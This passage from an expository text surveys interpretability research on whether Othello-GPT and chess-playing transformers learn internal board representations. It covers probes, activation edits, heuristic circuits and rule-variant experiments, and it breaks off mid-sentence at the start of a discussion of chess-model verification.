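### Changing one disc

To find out whether Othello-GPT uses the board, Li and colleagues changed a single disc in its activations. Call the true board $B$ and the same board with one disc changed $B'$. They ran the network on the moves of a partial game as far as layer 4 and took the vector $x$ of the last token. Training a probe means adjusting its weights until its output matches the board. Here they froze the weights and adjusted the vector, by repeated steps of

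$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probe's output, $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss when the correct answer is $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The derivative points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, so moving the opposite way brings the probe's reading closer to $B'$.

Li and colleagues then put the altered vector back and ran the next layer. In an example they show in detail, this layer undid the edit, and the probe again read the original colour. Attention had restored information about the true board from the earlier tokens, so they repeated the edit after every remaining layer. In the same example, the later layers then stopped reversing it.

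The last step compares the network's output with the rules. If $B'$ has $N$ legal moves, the error count is the number of illegal moves among the network's $N$ most probable moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one, so it adds two errors to the count.

Across 1,000 test cases, the unedited predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board. After the edit, the average was 0.12. Since a faulty list contains at least two errors, at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right list. Li and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, such as boards with two separate groups of discs. The average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so at least 97% of the lists were right.

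On an ordinary board, an edit could succeed by making the vector resemble one from another game, which the network would then continue as it had learned to. Unreachable boards rule out this explanation because no game leads to them, and no training example shows which moves are legal there. The later layers have to combine the states of the squares in a way that still works outside the training data. They could do that with a collection of rules that each depend on a few squares, a possibility discussed in the next section.

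Kenneth Li, the lead author, compares the network to a crow in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023). The crow, outside a window, hears two people call out their Othello moves and begins to call legal moves itself. The players find birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. Finding the seeds corresponds to the probe result. The edit corresponds to rearranging the seeds while the crow is distracted, after which the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

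The results depended on the layer at which editing began. Edits that began too early changed vectors that did not yet encode the board reliably, and edits that began near the end left too few layers to work out the new legal moves. An edit could also change other discs by accident, because a single vector encodes all 64 squares. Li and colleagues added a penalty for such side effects, but it made no consistent difference.

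A further experiment gives better evidence of selectivity. It changed each occupied square in turn and recorded how the probability of one move responded. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were nearly always those that made the move legal, namely the discs it would trap and the disc at the far end of the line. When a move trapped discs along two lines, breaking one line did not suppress the move, which is correct because one line is enough to make it legal. In the championship network, many other squares also affected the prediction, as one might expect if the network had learned something about good play.

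### From black and white to mine and yours

The failure of linear probes suggested that Othello-GPT stored the board in a nonlinear form. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original paper, expected the representation to be nonlinear, but the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing the colours from a simpler linear representation.

*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda, 2023) recounts the roughly 20 hours of work that led to its finding. Nanda noticed a neuron in layer 5 that seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when black was to move, and to the reverse when white was to move. In both cases, the disc on D1 belonged to the opponent and the disc on E2 to the player whose turn it was. The network seemed to distinguish "mine" from "yours" rather than black from white. This makes sense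 for a network that predicts the moves of both sides, because the rules are the same for each.

The recoding explains why linear probes failed. For an occupied square, let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. Then the colour, with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, is

$$c = t \times m$$

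Suppose the activations contain $m$ and $t$ along separate directions. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them, $am + bt + k$. Its outputs for the two cases in which the disc is black ($m = t = 1$ and $m = t = -1$) add up to $2k$, and so do its outputs for the two white cases, so no choice of weights can separate black from white. The same problem arose with LR and RL in the corridor with bumps. A probe with a hidden layer can combine $m$ and $t$ nonlinearly, and Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probes had learned to do this. The linear probes could still tell empty squares from occupied ones, which accounts for much of their accuracy.

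Nanda first tried a form of probe transfer. A linear probe trained only on positions with black to move was nearly perfect on those positions. It also worked fairly well on positions with white to move once Nanda swapped its labels, though less well in the corners of the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then tested the idea systematically on the original network. Linear probes for black and white reached at most 75.0% accuracy. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6%. The edit became simpler too. To change a disc from yours to mine, they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the vector at every layer:

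$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_{\text{square, mine}}$$

They scored the edits in the same way as Li and colleagues, and they also tried erasing discs from the board by adding the "empty" direction. The average number of errors was:

| Edit | No edit | Gradient descent | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a vector is at least as accurate as gradient descent and provides stronger evidence. Gradient descent can adjust 512 numbers separately for each input, so it could find an unusual change that happens to satisfy the probe. With a fixed direction, the experimenter can choose only how far to move along it.

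A linear representation also makes it easier to trace how the network works out the board. A square outside the centre is empty exactly when its token has not yet appeared. The first attention step collects the earlier tokens, and it raises a linear probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from occupied ones from 76.8% to 98.9%. Some attention heads, the units that select which earlier tokens to draw on, attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that had changed colour on the latest move. Subtracting it for one such disc should restore the disc's old colour. This cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the later layers use this information too, though the edit is less precise than the others.

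A failed probe may only mean that the researcher categorized the world differently from the network. The linear probes of 2022 failed because they had the wrong labels, although both sets of labels describe the same board. Nanda and colleagues describe this danger as "projecting our preconceptions".

Even the mine/yours probes treat the board as a list, with 64 squares times 3 states, or 192 unrelated directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions share parts. Their probe has one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state. It turns the activation into a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ and scores the claim that square $s$ is in state $c$ by

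$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top\, \mathbf{B}\, f_c$$

The probe uses the same three state vectors for every square. It matched the 99% accuracy of separate linear probes while using 58% as many parameters. An edit replaces one square's state vector with another and leaves the square's own vector unchanged. Lee and colleagues reported almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once.

Their scoring was stricter than before because it counted a move as predicted only if its probability exceeded 1%, instead of setting the number of predicted moves in advance. But they also tried many edit strengths separately for each test case, which makes the result look better. The reduction in parameters is also modest. The square vectors needed about 52 dimensions for 64 squares, so most of the shared structure lies in the three states.

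### How much of the score depends on flips

Probe accuracies near 99% are not conclusive, because much of the board is easy to predict. About half the squares are empty in a typical position, and many discs never change colour. The evidence for a learned board therefore has to come from the discs that do change. Garg measured how predictable the board is with baselines built from the list of moves, without the network.

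The simplest baseline uses only the position of the square and the number of moves so far, and its accuracy is 0.62. Adding information about the last four moves raises this to 0.66. The richest baseline also includes whether anyone has played on the square, which player did and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would be if discs never flipped. Its accuracy is 0.80 when squares are labelled black, white or empty, but only 0.64 on occupied squares alone. When the labels are mine, theirs and empty, the same information gives 0.81.

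The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. With the richest floor, the headroom is therefore precisely what the flips contribute. Garg's probes on the original network scored as follows:

| Labels | Probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
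| Mine, theirs, empty | linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe does worse than a predictor that ignores flips, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks them. Li and colleagues' own linear probes did somewhat better, with 79.6% accuracy at best, but that only matches the predictor that ignores flips. The linear mine/theirs probe closes 92% of the gap between that predictor and perfect accuracy, so the network must have worked out the effects of nearly all the flips.

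The 45% for the nonlinear probe needs more care. Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used, and describes the resulting shares as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe had an accuracy of 98.3%. Against Garg's floor, its share of the headroom would be

$$U = \frac{0.983 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} \approx 0.92$$

The two studies used different test positions, so the figure is approximate. Still, it suggests that the 45% mostly reflects how hard it is to learn a nonlinear probe from limited data, and that the information about flips was already present in the network. Garg also notes that a predictor with rough rules of thumb for flips would score above the 0.80 floor, which would leave less room for improvement that could be credited to the network.

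### Where the network uses the board

A probe can read the board from almost every layer of Othello-GPT, but the network does not use that board information at every layer. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, independently found the mine/yours coding and compared networks with one to eight layers. They took a partial game and two possible next moves, A and B. They ran the network on the game with move B, changed the vector at one layer until the probe read the board that move A would have produced, and checked whether the output came to resemble the output for the game with move A.

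In the eight-layer network, these edits worked best in the middle layers. They had no effect in the last two layers, even though the probe was most accurate there (99.5%), apparently because the network had finished using its representation of the board by then. A network with only four layers and one attention head per layer behaved much like the eight-layer one.

A single-layer network chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe read its board about as well as the board in the first layer of the large network, where accuracy was 90.8%. That is well above Garg's floor of 0.81, so even one layer seems to capture some flips. Yet editing this board did not change the moves as expected. One reason may be that the layer's output is converted directly into scores, essentially by a weighted sum. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations, such as an opposing disc next to the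 square together with a friendly disc beyond it, and a weighted sum captures those poorly. The single-layer network thus holds a partial board that a probe can read but that has no visible effect on its moves.

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, repeated the experiment on a newly trained network of the original size. They changed one disc after 20 moves and edited the vector only once, at a single layer, making the smallest change that would cause a linear probe to read the new board. On the squares whose legality should change, the new predictions were about ten times closer to the right answers for the edited board than to those for the original one. The error over the whole output fell by 70%. The edits succeeded on both reachable and unreachable boards.

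This single edit worked best after layers 4 and 5 and failed from layer 6 on, which agrees with the earlier findings. Brodjian and colleagues conclude that the early layers gather information from the list of moves, the middle layers hold it as a board, and the later layers compute legal moves from that board without going back to the list. They also found that edits can fail even when probes can read the board. The clearest case was a version of the game without flips, where probes were perfect and every edit failed. With the standard rules, other networks give the same result as the original. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the vector edit successfully in networks trained on several sets of rules.

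### Other routes to a legal move

If Othello-GPT always derived its moves from the board, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the legal moves. To check this, Nanda and colleagues used the model's final step to convert the output of every layer into move scores. They compared the first layer at which all the top moves were legal with the first at which the probes identified all 64 squares correctly. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared before the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

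Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to rely on simpler cues, such as whether a square is empty and what surrounds it. The probes' accuracy also drops towards the end. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network computes the board less well because simpler cues are enough, or uses those cues because the board is hard to compute. When they edited positions after move 30, the errors still fell from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using the board. They suggest that several mechanisms contribute to the same prediction, perhaps with simple cues giving a first guess in the early layers and the board refining it later.

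For networks trained on random games, the evidence supports a learned and causal world model, at least as a partial explanation. The board is also emergent in the sense defined earlier, because even a perfect list of legal moves does not determine it. Changing a single disc often leaves the list the same, and experimenters had to exclude such cases from their tests. Harding's third criterion remains untested here, because none of these experiments traced a predicted illegal move to a disc the network had represented incorrectly, then removed the error by correcting that disc.

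The network has to compute the board at each point in the game largely in parallel, from all the moves so far, because its eight layers are too few to work through as many as 59 moves in sequence. The results do not show that it updates a stored board move by move. An edit that changes the next prediction shows that the later layers use the board, but not that the altered board would carry over to the move after that.

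Othello also favours a world model more than language does. The current board contains everything relevant to which moves are legal, and predicting legal moves is the network's whole task. Nanda estimates that the board takes up roughly 128 of the network's 512 dimensions, which is worthwhile when the network doesn't need that space for anything else. A language model has many other things to predict, and simpler rules of thumb may work well enough for any one of them. Nanda therefore treats Othello-GPT as proof that next-token training can produce a world model, and leaves the question of how often it does to studies of language models.

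## Whether the Othello board is abstract or a set of local rules

Probes and edits show that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to choose legal moves, but they don't show how the network computes the board state. It might apply one general procedure, such as checking outwards from each new disc and flipping every line it traps, or it might use many separate rules, each for a few particular squares. Separate rules could also explain why edits worked on unreachable boards, since a rule that depends on a single line of squares works the same whether or not the full board is reachable.

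After examining individual neurons in the network's MLPs, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argued in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the network probably computes the board from many independent rules of thumb, each confined to a small area. They could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

### One neuron's rule

The main example is a neuron in the second layer. It becomes active when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning that the disc belongs to the player who has just moved. A neuron in the first layer suppresses it if B4 is empty.

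The rule is usually right. A4 is at the edge of the board, and a disc placed there must trap at least one opposing disc. If the trapped line runs along row 4, B4 and C4 now belong to the player who has just moved, and D4 probably does too. But the rule ignores colours. The move may have been legal because it trapped discs along a diagonal, in which case B4 or C4 may still belong to the other player. Lin and colleagues found that when this happens, the network doesn't reach the correct state for those squares until later layers.

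A similar pattern appears across the board. In the early layers, the probe's reading of a square often rises and falls before it settles, as it would if many unreliable rules were adding up. Some neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which also helps a little because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves.

### From the board to the legal moves

To find the legal moves, the later layers have to detect lines of an empty square, one or more opposing discs and a friendly disc. There are 1,036 such patterns across all squares, directions and line lengths, with 15 to 18 for each square. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detect one or more patterns for a single move with almost no misses or false alarms. In the fifth to seventh layers, such neurons covered 75.2% of the patterns.

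Switching off the pattern neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5%, compared with a change of 0.03% for other squares. Switching off those in the last layer raised the move's probability by 15%. Lin and colleagues suspect that the last layer evens out the probabilities because the training games gave every legal move the same chance.

These neurons are weak evidence against a world model. Once the board is known, the rules of Othello amount to a list of local patterns, and a network that checked every pattern would be applying the rules exactly. The main evidence for rules of thumb comes from neurons like the one for A4, which help to work out the board itself.

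Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction of the neuron's activation. The questions could be about the state of any square, the latest move or the discs it had flipped, and each prediction could use at most four questions. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Some of the others may follow rules that need more than four questions. For example, a move that traps three discs involves five conditions, one for the empty square, three for the opposing discs and one for the friendly disc.

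Singh and colleagues also tested whether the network relies on these neurons to predict legal moves. When they replaced the well-explained neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees, the network's predictions remained accurate. When they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average values, accuracy dropped sharply, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. The trees therefore capture much of what these neurons contribute.

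A second experiment tested individual rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons whose trees responded to the first pattern, then compared positions where only the first pattern was present with control positions where only the second was.

| Effect on the move | Target pattern, all squares | Control pattern, all squares | Target pattern, outer 48 squares | Control pattern, outer 48 squares |
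|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The effect is selective, particularly away from the centre, but far from complete. In about 70% of the target positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability even without the neurons that were supposed to detect it. Singh and colleagues conclude that they have missed other mechanisms. They point to circuits outside their rules that pass changes of ownership from move to move, described in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025).

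They also checked whether the network keeps more than one copy of the board. After the sixth layer, a linear probe read the state of the squares with 99.4% accuracy. When they erased the directions it used and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance for three states. A nonlinear copy could have survived, as one may have in the experiments on grammar. But the network seems to have only one linear copy of the board at that layer, even if many local rules contribute to it.

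### Whether such a board counts as a world model

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) accepts much of the evidence. The original nonlinear probes did not impress her, but the linear ones persuaded her after she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove the result. But she thinks a world model should be abstract, or compressed, and "algorithmically efficient", meaning it takes little work to use, as well as causal and relevant to the task.

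Mitchell doubts that a bag of heuristics meets the last two conditions, and compares Othello-GPT with two models of the planets. Ptolemy's system predicted the planets' positions fairly well using circles that moved along other circles. An orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, makes many questions about the planets easy to answer. If Lin and colleagues are right, Othello-GPT is closer to Ptolemy's system, because its rules are specific to one version of the game and would be hard to adapt to, say, a 10-by-10 board.

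One reply is that how a network computes a state is a separate question from whether it represents and uses that state. The definition by Li and colleagues requires a simple function for reading the state from the activations, but it doesn't limit how complicated the computation that produces those activations can be. They discuss Othello-GPT as having a world model and also relying on brittle heuristics. By this standard, the rule for A4 is part of how the network builds its model of the board.

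This reply answers the charge that there is no model, but it doesn't show that the model is abstract. Li and colleagues themselves say that the crucial question is often whether good performance will generalise beyond the test data, which is close to Mitchell's concern about brittleness. Adapting to a larger board may also be an unfair test of a trained network, because it has no tokens for the extra squares and would, in Wu's terms, have to make a new map.

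Readers of the post by Lin and colleagues questioned whether local rules are the opposite of an algorithm. One pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, which would look like many unrelated computations if a parallel machine ran them all at once. Another noted that a transformer can't build each board from the finished board of the previous move, because by the layer where that board is available, the current one is already complete. Othello-GPT therefore has to work with partial results, and rules that are usually right may be close to the best it can do.

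The first of these readers suggested telling the two apart by checking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. If it could, the list would amount to an algorithm laid out in parallel. Lin and colleagues report that the rule for A4 does not carry over when shifted across the board, which counts somewhat against a short description. But the rule works partly because A4 is on the edge, so this isn't a fair test. A better test would be to look for the rule's mirror image on D1, D2, D3 and D4, where the game's symmetry makes the same rule equally useful.

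### Structure shared between squares

Lee and colleagues used tensor-product probes, which combine one vector for the square with another for its state. The probes give some evidence that the model represents the board as more than 64 unrelated entries. They asked whether the separate linear probes could be compressed just as well without reference to squares and states.

Lee and colleagues shrank the linear probes with a standard method that keeps only the directions that contribute most to a table of weights. At the size of the tensor-product probe, the shrunken probes read the board with only 85% accuracy, and they needed about one and a half times as many parameters to reach 99%. This suggests that the division into squares and states captures something real, but the comparison is uneven. Lee and colleagues trained the tensor-product probe at its smaller size but shrank the linear probes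 after training, which doesn't necessarily keep the directions that matter most for accuracy.

The layout of the board also appears in the square vectors, although nothing in the probe specifies which squares are adjacent. Lee and colleagues found that about 60% of the vectors nearest to each square's vector belonged to that square's neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. Part of this structure comes from the game itself, since a probe trained on the same boards, with random codes in place of the network's activations, reached 24%. A probe trained on boards with randomly assigned states reached 3%.

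The network thus appears to encode some of the board's geometry that the statistics of the positions don't account for. Lee and colleagues' result concerns the form of the finished board representation, which many local rules could still produce together. They do not claim that the network computes with separate square and state vectors.

Cao and colleagues also found signs of more general categories. Linear probes on the activations could separate legal moves from illegal ones, and could distinguish moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing and moves by the wrong player. Cao and colleagues did not edit the directions the probes found, so it is unclear whether the network uses such categories or the probes pick up the combined effect of many local rules.

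### Changing the rules of the game

Another way to test abstraction is to change the game and check what stays the same. *MetaOthello* does this with four games on the same 8-by-8 board.

| Game | Which moves are legal | What happens to trapped discs |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | those that trap at least one disc | all of them change colour |
| NoMidFlip | the same as in Classic | only the outermost two in a line change colour |
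| DelFlank | those next to one of the player's own discs | they disappear from the board |
| Iago | the same as in Classic | the same as in Classic |

DelFlank also starts with the discs spread out. Iago is identical to Classic except that it scrambles which token stands for which square. Each experiment used a network with the same design as Othello-GPT, trained either on 20 million games of one kind or on a mixture of two kinds, with 20 million games of each. The input does not indicate which game is being played.

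They scored predictions by

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, U)}$$

where $P$ is the correct distribution over next moves, $Q$ is the network's prediction, $U$ gives every move the same probability, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the second distribution is from the first. A perfect prediction scores 1, uniform guessing scores 0 and anything worse is negative. Every network averaged at least 0.98.

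The researchers then trained separate linear probes for each game on a mixed network's activations. They measured the cosine similarity between matching probe directions, such as the two for "C3 is mine", which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was about 0.95 between Classic and NoMidFlip in the early and late layers, and it averaged about 0.67 between Classic and DelFlank. For unrelated probes, it was about 0.03.

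In a more important test, the researchers changed a disc in one game by adding the direction from the other game's probe. The network's predictions then matched the altered board almost as well as when they used the matching probe. This is not very surprising for NoMidFlip, because its boards differ from Classic boards only after a move traps at least three discs in a line. DelFlank is a harder case because it has a different starting position and test of legality, and its discs can vanish. The transfer in DelFlank suggests that the network represents "mine", "yours" and "empty" in largely the same format even when different rules produced the board.

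A shared format raises a problem when the same list of moves is legal in two games but leads to different boards, as often happens in the mixture of Classic and NoMidFlip. *MetaOthello* traces the model's solution to a small circuit in the middle layers. An MLP in the fourth layer writes information about which game is being played, mostly on the squares where the two boards differ, and an attention head in the fifth layer passes it on. For these ambiguous move lists, Classic's share of the probability on moves legal in only one of the games was 48% before any edit. Editing the circuit in one direction raised that share to 68%, and editing it in the other direction lowered it to 1%. The same edit on another attention head in the fifth layer had no effect.

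The network handles ambiguity differently with DelFlank. Random DelFlank games almost never stay legal in Classic for long. Out of 20 million, the researchers expected about 19 to still be legal at the tenth move. On sequences that are legal in both, the Classic probe is about 99% accurate in the fifth layer, but the DelFlank probe is only 67% accurate, though it works well on ordinary DelFlank games. Favoring Classic is correct for these sequences, because they are much more likely to come from Classic games. But the network's DelFlank board is still a local world model in Li and colleagues' sense, since it is reliable only for the kinds of game that DelFlank usually produces.

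### Changing the names of the squares

Iago is the purest invariance test in the set because every Iago game is a Classic game written in another notation. If the network had a single representation of the board, independent of notation, the Iago and Classic probes should use the same directions. Their similarity was about 0.03, no better than chance.

The two sets of directions could still have the same internal arrangement. Suppose one probe uses the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ for two squares, and the other uses $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$. Each vector is at right angles to its counterpart, so the similarity is 0, but a quarter turn makes both pairs match exactly. Procrustes alignment finds the best such turn for any number of vectors. If the rows of $A$ and $B$ are the matching directions, it looks for

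$$R^\ast = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \|AR - B\|^2$$

The condition on $R$ allows rotations and reflections but no stretching, so all lengths and angles within each set stay as they were.

After alignment, the similarity between the Classic and Iago probes rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random probes aligned the same way. The random baseline is high because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, more than the 98,304 numbers in one probe's 192 directions. But a rotation can't change the angles between a probe's directions, so a similarity of 0.98 means that the angles between the board's directions are nearly the same in the two notations.

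The researchers also fitted a single rotation to the full activations, using matching Classic and Iago games and pooling all the layers. They then ran the network on new Classic games, rotated its activations after one layer and ran the remaining layers on the result. Rotating after any of the first seven layers produced nearly perfect predictions in Iago's notation. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9. This is much better evidence than the similarity between probes, because the rotation worked on new games and the later layers could use the rotated activations.

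*MetaOthello* calls the representations "largely syntax-invariant up to a token permutation". They are not invariant in the stricter sense used for invariance tests here, because a change of notation changes them. A Classic probe applied directly to Iago games would use the wrong directions, but the directions keep the same arrangement relative to one another. Mathematicians would call this equivariance, meaning that a given change to the input always changes the representation in the same known way.

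The distinction also affects whether the network has one board or two. A neuron that responds to "C3 is mine" along the Classic direction would hardly respond to the same fact in an Iago game, so the network may need separate neurons for each notation. The rotation experiment can't settle this, since it would succeed whether the network had two copies of the same machinery or one shared set. For NoMidFlip and DelFlank, the directions overlap without any rotation, and the researchers reported edits using the other game's probe, which makes sharing more plausible for those games. They trained each network only once, on equal mixtures of two games, so another run or an uneven mixture might organise the boards differently.

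In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello (GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5). They reported up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, which does not rely on paired examples, and high similarity between the board features of different models. The board therefore isn't peculiar to the original network's design. But similarity between separate networks can't by itself show that one network uses a single board for two notations. Yuan and Søgaard also made no edits, so their results concern what the models represent, not what they use.

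### When two notations share a board

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (*mOthello*, 2024) had already applied a stricter test. They trained networks on Othello games written in several artificial languages, each with its own tokens for the squares. They then trained a probe with one hidden layer on games in one language and applied it, without any rotation, to games in another.

When the two languages shared no tokens, the probe was 53% accurate, below the 62% of Garg's simplest baseline. The board had therefore not carried over in any usable form. Hua and colleagues then added anchor tokens, which stand for the same squares in both languages, for a few of the squares. They also tried languages with a different structure, in which a move took up to three tokens or was written as a column and a row. The table shows the probes' accuracy in the second language.

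| Pair of languages | No shared tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per move in both | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| One token, and one to three tokens | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| One token, and column plus row | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Four shared tokens were enough for all three pairs. In a few cases, the probe read nearly the whole board correctly but with the two colours swapped, and Hua and colleagues counted this as a success. That seems reasonable for testing whether the network has a common format, though a later layer would still need information about which colour was which.

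Shared tokens can also link languages indirectly. When one language shared four tokens with each of two others, a probe transferred between those two with 97% accuracy, although they had no tokens in common. With 20 languages and no shared tokens, the languages fell into clusters, and probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between clusters. The researchers could not control which languages clustered together. Whether a network's board is independent of notation can thus depend on details of the training data unrelated to the game.

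Edits confirmed the difference. Hua and colleagues used a probe from one language to change a disc during a game in another, and counted errors as the original Othello study did. Without an edit, the average was 2.68 errors. In a network whose languages did not align, editing with the other language's probe gave 2.75 errors, no better than no edit, while the matching probe reduced the average to 0.28. In an aligned network, the two probes gave 0.20 and 0.19. The unaligned network had a working board in each language, and no one could have told from its ability to play that the boards were separate. Hua and colleagues did not look for a rotation between them, so these boards may well have had the same arrangement, as the boards in Iago did.

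Hua and colleagues first trained networks on games that all began with the same three moves, which left room for improvement. They then trained the networks further on a wider range of games in only one language. Predictions in the other language did not improve, even when the networks' internal boards were fully aligned across languages. They improved only when the networks had learned from the start to answer in a single notation, whichever language the game was in. One possible explanation is that a network with separate outputs for each language can get better at predicting moves from the board in one language without getting better at it in the other.

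## Whether chess models use the board that probes find in them

The best Othello results come from networks trained on random legal play. A network trained on championship games did worse, but it also had far less data. Chess allows a better comparison because players have put billions of games online. It is also a harder test because a square can be in 13 states (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in two colours) and each kind of piece moves differently. Even the full arrangement of pieces does not determine every legal move, since castling depends on whether the king and rook have moved.

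Two studies of chess networks seem to contradict each other. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, deleted pieces from a network's internal board and found that its moves changed to match the edited board. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, concluded that in most of their networks the board that probes find has no causal effect on next-move prediction.

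### A board learned from human games

Karvonen trained two transformers, one with 8 layers and one with 16, on 16 million games from the chess site Lichess. The input was the game record in ordinary notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with one token per character. The smaller network chose legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. They scored 46% and 64% respectively against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, with draws counted as half a win. Memorised games can't explain this, because in a random sample of 100 games, each one differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

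Karvonen then trained a linear probe for each square and layer on 10,000 games and tested it on another 10,000. Following the mine/yours finding in Othello, Karvonen used separate probes for white's and black's moves. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network and 99.1% in the smaller one, compared with about 75% in untrained networks.

The larger network's probe closes 98% of the gap between the untrained network's accuracy (74.7%) and a perfect score. That baseline is probably too low, because a predictor that remembered only the last piece to arrive on each square would get much of the board right, since "Nf3" names both the piece and the square. Accuracy per square also overstates how often the whole board is right. An error rate of 0.4% over 64 squares averages 0.26 errors per board, which guarantees only that about three quarters of the boards are entirely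 correct. The probes do identify the pieces well, so empty squares don't explain their high accuracy. For every kind of piece, they scored at least 0.97 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, while probes on untrained networks scored between 0.47 and 0.69.

### Deleting a piece

To test whether the network uses this board, Karvonen had it generate a move, such as a pawn from c2 to c3, and then deleted that pawn from its activations by subtracting a multiple of the probe's "my pawn on c2" direction at several layers. The game record stayed the same. Karvonen did this in 5,000 positions, sampled five moves in each, and checked whether they were legal on the real board and on the board without the piece.

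| Network | Edit | Legal on real board (%) | Legal on altered board (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | none | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers | piece deleted | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers | none | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers | piece deleted | 81.8 | 90.4 |

The unedited networks score only about 40% on the altered board because they often move the piece that the test removes. An edit could therefore raise the score just by discouraging the network from moving that piece, even if the network still treated c2 as occupied.

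The figures for the real board help to rule out the possibility that the edit only discourages one piece from moving. In the larger network, 92.0% of moves were legal on the altered board but only 85.4% on the real one, so at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only with the piece gone. An example would be a queen moving from d3 to the vacated square c2. The unedited network almost never makes such moves, and discouraging one piece from moving would not produce them, but they make sense if the later layers treat the vacated square as empty.

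The edit is not fully selective, because the probes also read the other pawns less distinctly after Karvonen deleted the c2 pawn. About 8% of the larger network's moves were still illegal on the altered board. Trying many edit strengths for each position raised the success rate to about 98%, but choosing the strength after seeing the results makes the test easier to pass.

Human games also vary in the skill of the players. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% in an untrained network. Karvonen subtracted the average activations in low-skill games from those in high-skill games to get a "skill vector". When games began with 20 random moves, the larger network won only 16.7% of the time, and adding the vector raised this to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, the vector raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%.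 The skill probe classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as low-skill, so the network had probably been imitating weak players, and its losses in those games don't show that it had lost track of the board.

### Searching for games that force an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity began with behaviour. Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal moves after a sequence of moves $s$, and $m(s)$ the move the network chooses. The network is sound if

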